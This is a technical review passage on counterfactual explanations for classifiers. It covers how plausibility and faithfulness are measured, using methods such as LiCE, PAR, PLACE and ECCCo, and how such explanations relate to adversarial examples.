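If a classifier compares raw features with prototypes, we can calculate exactly how much an input can change before its classification does. Voráček and Hein showed that such a classifier keeps the correct class for 73.0% of the MNIST test images under every change of Euclidean length up to 1.58, with pixel values between 0 and 1. One of the neural networks they compared it with was proven to do the same for 62.8% of the images, and it kept the correct class for 81.9% under the attacks that researchers tried. The network's true figure lies between the two, so these results don't show which classifier is more robust. A classifier can also use the known distance to the boundary to decide when to refuse a classification, and *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (2022) uses counterfactuals to explain such refusals.

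Exact answers are also possible for some neural networks. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) used mixed-integer programming to find provably nearest counterfactuals for neural networks on three tabular datasets, including credit data. The running times were comparable to those of gradient searches. However, Voráček and Hein note that calculating exactly the smallest change to an input that changes its class has been feasible only for fairly small networks.

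Deep prototype networks are an intermediate case, because one can calculate with their prototypes but may need a great many of them. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the prototypes that match best. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that classifies a bird as a royal penguin because of its beak. Another image could match the beak prototype equally well but be classified as an emperor penguin because of weaker matches that the explanation leaves out.

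Soria and colleagues therefore calculated how many of the best matches an explanation must list to guarantee the class. The average was 8.8 on MNIST, 25 for models of cars and 239 for bird species, and misclassified images usually needed more. Soria and colleagues conclude that such explanations are too large for people to use, which weakens the case that the networks are interpretable. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to newer networks, many of which use cosine similarity or Gaussian densities instead of Euclidean distance.

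For tables with a few meaningful features, a prototype classifier of similar accuracy is therefore often the better choice, since its counterfactuals are exact and take little computation. For photographs, comparing pixels loses too much accuracy, and comparing codes means the input is no longer known exactly. Training a prototype classifier to imitate a deep network does not avoid this tradeoff, because the formulas would then give the prototype classifier's boundary rather than the network's.

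## Making counterfactuals plausible and measuring whether they are

Researchers call a counterfactual plausible if it could be real, but they may mean that it is likely given all the data, that it is likely for its new class, or that a person would believe it. A counterfactual can be plausible in one of these senses and not in the others.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants and refused 900 of them and accepted 100. A search finds two counterfactuals for a refused applicant. In the records, 46 people resemble counterfactual A, and the lender refused 45 of them. Counterfactual B resembles 22 people, and the lender accepted 20 of them.

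| | Share of all applicants | Share of accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual A | 4.6% | 1% |
| Counterfactual B | 2.2% | 20% |

A is the more common kind of applicant, but B is far more typical of people who get loans. The applicant might still find B absurd, for instance if it would require a 58-year-old nurse to become a 30-year-old engineer.

Papers usually report the logarithm of such a probability, so values closer to zero are better here. Among accepted applicants, B scores $\ln 0.2 = -1.6$ and A scores $\ln 0.01 = -4.6$. For continuous features, papers use a probability density instead of the share.

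### Likely under all the data

The reconstruction penalty of Dhurandhar and colleagues and the latent search of REVISE are both meant to produce inputs that resemble the data in general. The usual measures of this resemblance include reconstruction error (used in *Fair Recourse for All*), the average distance to the nearest training examples, and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours.

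Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, criticize several of these approaches. The local outlier factor depends on the size of the dataset. Some methods keep the counterfactual within the region spanned by the original's nearest neighbours, but that region can contain outliers. A VAE gives only a lower bound on the likelihood. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on every training example, and Gaussian mixtures use a few larger bumps. Both handle categorical features badly because they rely on distances.

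Němeček and colleagues use a sum-product network instead. It builds a probability from simple distributions over single features, multiplying some and taking weighted averages of others. Suppose 60% of applicants belong to a group in which half are managers and 80% own their home. In the remaining 40%, a tenth are managers and 20% own their home. Within each group, the two features are independent. The probability of a manager who owns a home is then

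$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.248,$$

while a manager who rents has a probability of 0.092. The calculation is exact and needs no distance between categories.

Their method, LiCE, puts this network into a mixed-integer optimisation, which can either maximise the likelihood or require a minimum likelihood while keeping the change small. The optimiser needs linear expressions, so LiCE replaces each weighted sum with its largest term. In the example, this gives 0.24 instead of 0.248. At each sum, this approximation lowers the logarithm by at most the logarithm of the number of terms.

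A method that only maximises likelihood may suggest large changes, because the most typical applicant may be very different from the one who wants a loan. Němeček and colleagues illustrate this with a refused loan from a German credit dataset. C-CHVAE and two other methods shortened the loan by a year or more, and another cut the amount by more than two thirds. LiCE changed a single feature, while every other method changed at least three.

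### Likely for the new class

Resembling the data in general is not enough, as the supposed 3 that still looked like a 5 showed. Prototype guidance was meant to fix this, but an autoencoder trained without class labels may mix the classes in its latent space, and an average of nearby codes can then decode to a malformed example. In *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations*, Sajja, Mukherjee and Dwivedi (2023) therefore train the autoencoder and a classifier on the same codes, minimising

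$$w_1 L_{\text{class}} + w_2 L_{\text{recon}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{recon}}$ the reconstruction error. This separates the classes in latent space. If the original labels are unavailable, the predictions of the model under explanation can replace them. The search itself is the one by Van Looveren and Klaise.

On five tabular datasets, the gains were small and mixed. The new autoencoder left more features unchanged on four datasets and fewer on one. Realism, measured by IM1, improved on two datasets, stayed the same on one and got worse on two, including the breast cancer data, where IM1 rose from 1.16 to 1.43.

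The prototypes became more stable. On the task of distinguishing odd digits from even ones, the ordinary autoencoder often produced malformed prototypes, while the new one produced a clean 9 for all three even digits that Sajja and colleagues show. But a prototype that is the same for every input is less informative about any one of them. A 4 needs little change to become a 9, whereas a 2 may be closer to another odd digit.

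In one example, a model predicted that a 24-year-old defendant would reoffend. The ordinary autoencoder's counterfactual raised his age to 48 but left him in the category "25 or under". The counterfactual from the new autoencoder, which used labels, changed both age features consistently, to 38 and "25 to 45". Labels helped the autoencoder learn which features go together, but the result still wasn't sensible, because it also raised his prior offences from 0 to 12, which would normally make reoffending seem more likely.

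Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) model the new class directly in *PAR*. They fit one sum-product network to accepted applicants and another to refused ones, then train a generator to produce changes that are likely under the first network and unlikely under the second. They divide continuous features, such as income, into ranges so the networks can treat every feature as a category. After the generator proposes a counterfactual, a short search removes unnecessary changes. The table compares PAR with LiCE on census data and two credit datasets.

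| Dataset | Method | Valid | Features changed | Negative log-likelihood | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | LiCE | 92.0% | 2.90 | 12.85 | 17.7 |
| | PAR | 98.5% | 3.26 | 11.27 | 1.1 |
| German Credit | LiCE | 99.1% | 1.22 | 29.54 | 2.9 |
| | PAR | 100% | 3.59 | 18.91 | 1.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE | 6.1% | 5.20 | 27.41 | 122.5 |
| | PAR | 99.2% | 2.22 | 15.13 | 1.3 |

The likelihood scores for PAR and LiCE are not directly comparable, because Sabu and colleagues scored PAR on banded features and LiCE on raw ones. PAR has the lower negative log-likelihood throughout, which means its counterfactuals are scored as more likely. But banding raises the likelihood without making a counterfactual more realistic, since far more people earn between £30,000 and £35,000 than exactly £31,417. The two methods were also tested on different classifiers, one for each kind of feature.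 PAR's speed advantage is easier to accept, since it does most of its computation in advance.

Sabu and colleagues also trained the generator without the loss term that rewards a change of class, so it relied on likelihood. Before the final search, 87% of its counterfactuals were still valid on the census data, but only 18% were on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on German Credit. The classifier can therefore reject an applicant who looks typical of those the lender accepted, so validity has to be checked with the classifier itself.

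### A high density and a poor picture

Images make the limits of density scores visible. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, present PLACE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space with an explicit density term. The density comes from a normalizing flow, an invertible network $F$ that maps codes to a simple distribution $p_0$. Since $F$ is invertible, the density of a code $z$ for class $y$ has an exact formula:

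$$\log p_F(z \mid y) = \log p_0(F(z) \mid y) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial F}{\partial z} \right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around $z$. PLACE then looks for a code $z'$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \max\big(0.5 + \epsilon - p(y' \mid D(z')),\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \|z' - z\|_2 - \lambda_3 \log p_F(z' \mid y') + \lambda_4 \,\text{LPIPS}(x, D(z')).$$

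Here $z$ is the original's code, $y'$ is the target class and $p(y' \mid D(z'))$ is the probability the classifier gives $y'$ for $D(z')$. The terms reward a change of class, a short move in latent space, a high density for the new class and visual similarity to the original. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first term has no further effect once the new class's probability reaches 0.55.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a trained network and compares the resulting features. Lower values mean more similar images. LPIPS is useful because pixel-by-pixel distances match human perception poorly, as *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes.

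The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the measure of realism used earlier for GdVAE, takes the features that an image network called Inception computes for two sets of images, usually real and generated ones, and compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and counterfactuals have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is $1 + 1 = 2$. Because the FID compares whole sets of images, a generator that ignored its input and produced any realistic face could score well.

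Lenkiewicz and colleagues tested PLACE on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, by changing whether a classifier detected a smile. They compared it with REVISE and with CLARITY, which trains several classifiers in the latent space to smooth the search. Every counterfactual was valid.

| Method | LPIPS from the original (lower is closer) | FID (lower is more realistic) | Log density of the code (higher is likelier) |
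|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITY | 0.244 | 105.01 | −2,210 |
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.67 | −1,909 |
| PLACE | 0.210 | 124.27 | −1,951 |

REVISE has the best density but by far the worst images. Its FID of 443 indicates that the images were unrealistic. Its LPIPS of 0.952 means that they barely resembled the original faces, although a perfect photograph of someone else could also score badly on LPIPS. CLARITY has the worst density and the best FID, so density and FID rank the three methods in opposite orders on these faces.

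Lenkiewicz and colleagues present better density as PLACE's main achievement. On CelebA, PLACE had better density than only one of the two comparison methods, CLARITY. On handwritten digits, it had better density than both, at −121 against −134 and −136, but they report no FID for the digits.

They do not explain REVISE's result, but there are two likely reasons. First, the density is measured on the code, and a code with high density can still decode to a bad image. Second, a very high density can be a warning sign, because in many dimensions the densest point is unlike almost every real example. For instance, the density of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions peaks at the origin, but nearly every sample lies about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ units away, where the log density is about 500 lower.

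Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found the same problem in models that assign densities to whole images. They steered diffusion models towards their densest regions and got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and blurring an image raised its likelihood. By contrast, the most likely images in the earlier *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) were of high quality, but they tended to show small objects on large, plain backgrounds. A real photograph can therefore get a lower density score because it is busy.

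It therefore makes more sense to aim for the density that real examples have than for the maximum. Siekiera and Kramer (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Medical Imaging*, do something close to this with chest X-rays, turning scans of enlarged hearts into healthy ones and the reverse. They train a VAE together with a classifier, fit a sum-product network to the codes, and penalise

$$\big|\log p(z') - \log p(z)\big|,$$

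the difference in log-likelihood between the new code and the old one. The penalty hardly mattered. Switching it on changed the FID by at most 1.5 points, and on the whole it slightly lowered validity.

The VAE's settings mattered much more. When Siekiera and Kramer weakened the term that packs the codes together, reconstructions became sharper and the FID fell from about 394 to 300. But validity fell from 100% to roughly 50%, and to 3% when an ordinary neural classifier replaced the sum-product network. The FID mostly measured how well the VAE could reproduce an X-ray, so they suggest measuring counterfactuals relative to the VAE's reconstruction of the original.

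### Grading an autoencoder with an autoencoder

Reconstruction error is a weak test of anything a decoder has produced. In the earlier example of applicants whose rent is a third of their income, the autoencoder's outputs all lie on one line. The same autoencoder returns any point on that line unchanged, so the error is zero even if the line describes real applicants badly. Similarly, if a decoder has already smoothed a hairline fracture out of an image, a second pass changes the image little, and the error is low even though the fracture is missing. A separately trained autoencoder provides a better test, but if it has the same design and training data, it will probably lose the same details.

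Density scores are also less informative when a method has optimised them directly. PAR trains its generator to score well under the same sum-product network that later evaluates it, and PLACE optimises both LPIPS and density, which are then used in the comparison. Good scores therefore show that the optimisation worked, but not necessarily that the counterfactuals are plausible. An independent test would use a different kind of model, fitted to data that the method has not used.

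Averages can also hide groups that the autoencoder has learned badly. Suppose 5% of applicants live in an expensive city and pay half their income in rent. The autoencoder's code is a single number, and it has fitted the line that suits everyone else. Given an applicant from the city with £30,000 of income and £15,000 of rent, it returns £31,500 and £10,500, so the score marks a real applicant as unusual. A latent search would also start by cutting her rent by £4,500, before looking for any change that would affect the classifier's decision. The average error stays small because this happens to only one applicant in twenty. Computing the error for each group exposes the problem, which can then be addressed by collecting more data from the group, lengthening the code or giving the autoencoder the group as an extra input.

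Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested the common scores on images and found that many favor tiny, adversarial-looking changes. A counterfactual almost identical to a real photograph will have both a low reconstruction error and a low FID. IM1 and IM2 are also affected by how easy each class is to reconstruct, and they are hard to compare across papers because each paper trains its own autoencoders. On more complex images, each score barely differed across three very different methods. Hvilshøj and colleagues also judged that prototype guidance, with Alibi's default settings, mostly produced images no better than those from Wachter and colleagues' method.

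One proposed check runs each counterfactual through a second classifier, called an oracle. Tiny adversarial changes tend to fool only one model, so the oracle usually won't assign the new class to inputs altered this way. The check works less well if the two classifiers share a weakness. For images with several labels, another measure tracks which other labels change. Adding make-up to a face may reasonably change "wearing lipstick", but it should not change "smiling".

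Running the whole method without requesting any change shows how much the autoencoder alone distorts an image. A good method should return nearly the same image. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) does this repeatedly and measures how far the result drifts from the original, in pixels and in LPIPS.

### Believable to a person

Few methods optimise for what people find believable. Developers can add rules from experts or use LPIPS as a rough approximation of how people judge image similarity, but measuring believability requires asking people.

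In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on quick drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. Both networks were at least 97% accurate. They then randomly selected 50 digits and 30 drawings that the networks had misclassified.

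Forty-two computer science students edited the digits and five edited the doodles, using a tool for drawing and erasing. They saw each image with the network's wrong label and the correct one, and were asked to make changes that would help the program get it right. Half of the students who edited digits had to make the smallest changes possible. Delaney and colleagues then ran four methods on the same images: REVISE and the methods of Wachter and colleagues, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and Van Looveren and Klaise.

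People, even the students who had to change as little as possible, made much larger changes to the digits than every method except REVISE. REVISE's changes were about as large as people's or larger, depending on the distance measure. When a network mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the methods that produced a result altered a few scattered pixels. REVISE found no counterfactual for that doodle or for many of the others.

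On both datasets, the human versions were also closer to prototypes of the correct class than those from any of the four methods. Delaney and colleagues measured this by using typical training examples as the prototypes and comparing how the edited image and the prototype would each adjust the network's weights in training. The network treats two images as more similar when their adjustments are more alike.

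Results on other measures were less consistent. The table shows the network's average confidence in the correct class over many runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, and a score based on the local outlier factor. Higher is better for both.

| | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles | Outlier score, digits | Outlier score, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
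| Dhurandhar and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The network classified REVISE's images with the lowest confidence of any method, and with much lower confidence than the human versions. But REVISE did much better than people on the outlier score for both datasets, so using that score alone would have favored REVISE.

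Before making these comparisons, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the human edits of each image. Averaging doesn't undermine the finding about size, because the averaged edit can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average. It may exaggerate how close the edits are to prototypes, since it removes individual quirks. The task also matters, because people who want to help a program recognise a 5 have good reason to draw a very clear one. They might make a smaller change if asked to show where the program's decision flips.

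For tabular data, researchers usually ask people for ratings instead. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, including feasibility, consistency and trust. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compare such ratings with automatic scores in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. They generated counterfactuals for data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease with Alibi's prototype-guided method, which found a valid one for only 42% to 50% of the test cases. They then had 167 people rate 85 of the counterfactuals for plausibility, understandability and three other qualities.

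Of seven automatic measures, only the trust score correlated reliably with the combined rating across all the data, at 0.31. Distance to the nearest training examples, a standard measure of plausibility, had a correlation with an absolute value below 0.1. Several measures correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom data, others correlated positively on the obesity data, and none correlated reliably on the heart data. Combining measures did not help much. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could have missed moderate correlations, but a measure good enough to replace human judges should have shown a clear one.

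### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual still looks like its old class | The penalty rewards resemblance to the data in general | Add a prototype or a density model for the new class |
| The prototype decodes to a malformed example | The classes overlap in latent space | Train the autoencoder with class labels, or average fewer codes |
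| The density is high but the picture is poor | The score rates the code and not the image, or the search has gone to an untypical peak | Aim for the density of real examples, and check FID and the images themselves |
| Fine detail disappears before the search starts | The code is too short, or the VAE packs its codes too tightly | Run the method with no change requested, compare results with the reconstruction, and improve the decoder |
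| Scores are excellent but nobody can see the change | The scores reward tiny changes | Check the class with a second, independently trained classifier |
| The method wins only on scores that it optimises | It grades itself | Score it with a different kind of model, fitted to unseen data |
| Results are odd for one group of people | The autoencoder has learned mainly from everyone else | Compute the error by group, then add data or give the autoencoder the group as an input |
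| Features contradict each other, such as age and age band | The model has not learned an exact rule | Impose the rule as a constraint, or calculate one feature from the other |
| Categories change for no clear reason | The method treats categories as points on an arbitrary scale | Use a sum-product network or learn distances between categories |
| The result is typical of the new class but the model's decision stays the same | The plausibility term outweighs the class term | Raise the weight of the class term and run every result through the model |
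| The result is realistic but requires many large changes | The search maximises likelihood | Set a minimum likelihood and minimise the change |
| Scores are good but users are unconvinced | The scores do not capture what these users care about | Ask users to rate examples or to make their own |

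## Checking that the explanation reflects the classifier and not the autoencoder

Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays only by a small label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. In the training data, the label and cloudy lungs usually occur together, so an autoencoder learns to change them together. A search for a healthy version of a scan then clears the lungs and fades the label. The counterfactual is valid and plausible, but a doctor who sees it will probably conclude wrongly that the classifier relies on the lungs, especially if the autoencoder draws lungs well.

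*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as explaining one black box with another. A change in the image may come from the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's training or quirks of the search, and it is hard to tell which. A counterfactual is faithful if it reflects what the classifier has learned and not what the autoencoder adds.

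### ECCCo and the case for faithfulness

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show that validity can't establish whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier or the autoencoder. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues left the 9 almost unchanged, a method that minimises the classifier's uncertainty produced something like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, produced a much more believable 7. The network gave all three a very high probability of being a 7.

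They call a counterfactual $x'$ for the class $y'$ plausible if it could come from $p(x \mid y')$, the true distribution of that class, and faithful if it could come from $p_\theta(x \mid y')$, the distribution that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, has learned for the class.

A classifier does not normally produce examples, but one can draw them from it. Let the energy $E_\theta(x \mid y')$ be minus the classifier's raw score for $y'$, so that inputs with high scores have low energy. Starting from a random input, one repeats the step

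$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2} \nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y') + \epsilon_j r_j,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is the step size and $r_j$ is random noise. If the network has a good model of 7s, the results look like 7s, and otherwise they may look like static. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the class.

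Altmeyer and colleagues' own method, ECCCo, puts the energy into the search:

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell(f(x'), y') + \lambda_1 d(x, x') + \lambda_2 E_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3 \Omega(x').$$

The method uses no autoencoder, and its first two terms are the familiar class loss and distance. The third moves the counterfactual to where the classifier's score for the new class is high. The last, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty. It grows when conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to work out which classes are reasonable for an input, finds several.

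The table shows results for data on Californian house prices. The first model is an ensemble of ordinary networks, and the second is an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate examples of each class as well as to classify. Lower values are better throughout.

| | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
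| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both models, so a user who saw only those couldn't tell that one model had learned the data much better. ECCCo's counterfactuals were far less plausible for the ordinary ensemble, and Altmeyer and colleagues think this accurately reflects that model.

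ECCCo's lead on faithfulness is weaker evidence, because the method minimises the same energy used to generate the samples for the score. The differences on the digits were also tiny. On the simplest network, ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE scored 0.248. The score requires gradients, so it can't be used with decision trees. The energy term also sometimes pushed counterfactuals too far. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) adds that a classifier learns both features and the boundaries between classes, and that a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both.

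### Is an implausible counterfactual any use?

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a counterfactual can describe a model faithfully only if the change could happen in practice. According to the paper, a search for the smallest change may exploit a local irregularity in the classifier that doesn't reflect how its output varies more widely. On this view, the speckled 7 correctly shows the classifier's behaviour at one point but is misleading about its behaviour elsewhere. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, likewise make realism one of three conditions for faithfulness.

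This objection applies more strongly to the method of Wachter and colleagues, which searches for the nearest change, than to ECCCo, which searches for inputs that the classifier scores highly. But both methods have a practical problem, because a loan applicant can't act on an impossible combination of income and debt, even if it accurately describes the lender's model.

Kelly and colleagues argue that counterfactuals used to audit a model don't need to be realistic, because an auditor wants to know if a small change unrelated to disease makes the classifier call a healthy scan diseased. Their method uses no generator. It takes the scan most similar to the healthy one that the classifier calls diseased, and masks parts of it to find a minimal set of pixels that accounts for that decision. It then moves the pixels in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, enlarging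 the patch if necessary, until the predicted class changes. Users can choose the patch, so in the pneumonia example they could change the lungs and the label separately.

The better version of the method changed the class of 85% of brain scans while keeping them within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and 67% of skin lesion photographs within 0.48. It outperformed a GAN and a diffusion model when only small changes were allowed, though on the skin images both succeeded more often at larger distances. The measure counts any small change that switches the class as a success, including an adversarial one. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

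In the doctoral dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) calls pursuing plausibility "at all costs" misguided because it can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. Plausibility can still be a second requirement. When someone must act on a decision, it is sensible to produce a plausible counterfactual and then test how much of it comes from the classifier.

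### Comparing the input with its reconstruction

The quickest test is to run the classifier on the original input $x$ and on its reconstruction $D(E(x))$. If the two predictions differ, the autoencoder has altered something the classifier uses, and part of any later change in the prediction comes from the reconstruction error.

In the earlier example of income and rent, the autoencoder turned £30,000 of income and £15,000 of rent into £31,500 and £10,500. If the lender's model refuses anyone whose rent is above 40% of income, it refuses the applicant but accepts her reconstruction, so reconstruction alone changes the class before the search begins. She needs to reduce her rent by only £3,000, but the explanation suggests a reduction of £4,500 and a £1,500 rise in income. The counterfactual would be the same if the lender's limit were 35% or 45%.

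Cohen and colleagues found a milder form of this in their X-ray work, where reconstruction alone lowered the predicted probability of disease. Altmeyer and colleagues found a possible slight effect even with simple compression, when they ran a version of ECCCo on a limited number of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Unfaithfulness rose from 0.243 to 0.246 for the simplest digit network but stayed at 0.248 for a convolutional network. They suggest that less robust models are sensitive to the small variations that compression discards.

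It is worth reporting how many inputs change class when reconstructed, separately for each class, and how far the probabilities move on average. The decoded result needs the same check. When Bender and colleagues rank directions in their extended version of DiDAE, they count an edit only if the decoded image changes the real classifier's decision, not just that of its linear approximation, and the intended feature has demonstrably changed.

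A good result on this check does not show that the explanation is faithful to the classifier. In the pneumonia example, the autoencoder may reproduce the label perfectly. The classifier then treats the original and the reconstruction alike, but the counterfactual is still misleading.

### Changing the autoencoder

An explanation that reflects the classifier should stay largely the same when the autoencoder is replaced. This can be tested by training a second autoencoder, repeating the search, and comparing which features change and in which direction. The results need not match exactly, since two good decoders can render the same change differently.

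Suppose the second autoencoder has learned from applicants in the expensive city, where rent is half of income. It returns the applicant unchanged, but every candidate it can produce has that same ratio of rent to income, so the lender's model rejects them all. The search therefore finds no counterfactual, although the first autoencoder led to immediate acceptance by the same model.

Kelly and colleagues' comparison of a GAN and a diffusion model provides some evidence that counterfactuals can reflect the generator as well as the classifier. They measured how much the brain scans differed from one another before and after each method changed them. The GAN's counterfactuals were much more alike than the original scans, which suggests that it had learned one shortcut and applied it to every scan. The diffusion model's counterfactuals were less alike than the originals. Both methods were used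 to explain the same classifier, so the difference must come from the generators. Kelly and colleagues note, however, that shortcuts in the classifier may have made the GAN's behaviour worse.

Training the second autoencoder on the same data with a new random seed is a weak test, because both autoencoders may have learned the same associations. In the pneumonia example, both would clear the lungs and fade the label together. An autoencoder trained on scans from hospitals that print no label would be more informative. It could clear the lungs but not draw the label, so if the classifier depended on the label alone, the search would fail.

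Another check is to keep the autoencoder and change the classifier. If two classifiers that behave differently yield the same counterfactuals, the explanation mostly reflects the data. Prototype guidance without a prediction loss is especially prone to this problem.

### Trying an untrained classifier

The extreme case is a classifier with random weights. It has learned nothing about the classes, so if the method still turns a cheetah into a leopard, the leopard's features must come from another part of the method, such as the autoencoder.

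*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* included such a network in a 2023 evaluation of seven classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The method adds noise to a photograph, then removes it while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards a new class. The main comparison covers 300 photographs per classifier and pairs of similar classes, such as mashed potato and carbonara. The comparison also uses other trained classifiers to check each result independently.

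Gradients from ordinary classifiers are noisy, so the standard version of the method also uses a robust classifier, one trained to resist adversarial changes. It projects the robust classifier's gradient onto a 30° cone around the gradient of the classifier being explained. The last column below gives the results without the robust classifier. The ranges run from the least to the most accepting of the independent classifiers.

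| Classifier under explanation | Valid | Independent classifiers that accept the new class | The same, without the robust helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (robust) | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| UNet (trained on noisy images) | 99% | 36–57% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 1–3% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

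As hoped, none of the untrained network's counterfactuals were valid. Yet independent classifiers assigned 14–23% of its images to the requested class, and almost all of this effect disappeared without the robust classifier. In such a high-dimensional space, a random gradient is nearly at right angles to the robust one, so the projection ends up on the edge of the cone, where the component along the robust gradient is $\sin 30°$, or half the length of the step. The robust classifier was therefore adding features of the new class that the untrained network had never learned.

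The evaluation recommends discarding every image that the classifier being explained does not assign to the new class. This would have removed all of the untrained network's images, but not the helper's contribution to the other networks' valid counterfactuals. That contribution may be large. For ConvNeXt, independent classifiers accepted 28–54% of counterfactuals with the helper and 1–20% without it.

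### Checking the new class with another classifier

The same table shows how an independent classifier can expose adversarial changes. The other classifiers assigned the robust network's counterfactuals to the new class about 70% of the time. Most of the remaining combinations were below 50%, though a few were higher, such as the 64% of Swin's images that ConvNeXt classified as the new class. It was thus easy to change an ordinary classifier's prediction in ways that did not lead other classifiers to assign the new class.

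Neither accuracy nor a realism score would have predicted this result. The robust network classified only 57.9% of photographs correctly, the lowest accuracy reported for any of the trained classifiers, while ConvNeXt and Swin were above 87%. ConvNeXt's images had the best FID, at 0.80, compared with 1.87 for the robust network's. The robust network also changed the photographs more. Acceptance dropped sharply for every classifier when the classes were unrelated, such as an animal and a food.

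The 2023 evaluation attributes low acceptance to faults in the classifiers, not in the method. Users should trust a classifier less if its decision changes when nothing important about the image has changed, and a counterfactual that shows this is working as intended.

However, this test can give the wrong answer about faithfulness. In the pneumonia example, an independent classifier that uses the lungs would accept the misleading counterfactual, because the lungs are clear, and reject a faithful one in which only the label had faded. Acceptance by a different kind of model is therefore evidence that the change is real, but much weaker evidence that the first classifier relied on it.

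A retrained copy of the classifier avoids some of this because it has probably learned the same shortcut from the same data but not the same accidental weaknesses. Bender and colleagues define the non-adversarial rate as the share of class changes that also work on a retrained model. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies a similar test to graphs (nodes joined by links) and adds that most inputs close to a counterfactual should also belong to the new class.

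### When counterfactuals and adversarial examples coincide

Testing against other models is necessary because the search objective often cannot separate an explanation from an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues worked this out for the case where a classifier's score is linear near the input, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$. Let $m$ be the difference between the target score and the current one. With squared distance weighted by $\lambda$, the method of Wachter and colleagues changes the input by

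$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\, w.$$

The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest change that reaches the boundary, where the score is zero. Its step is $-s(x)\,w / \|w\|^2$. When the target score is zero, the two changes have the same direction, and they become identical as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The Carlini and Wagner attack also moves the input along $w$, by an amount that depends on the attack's own weight.

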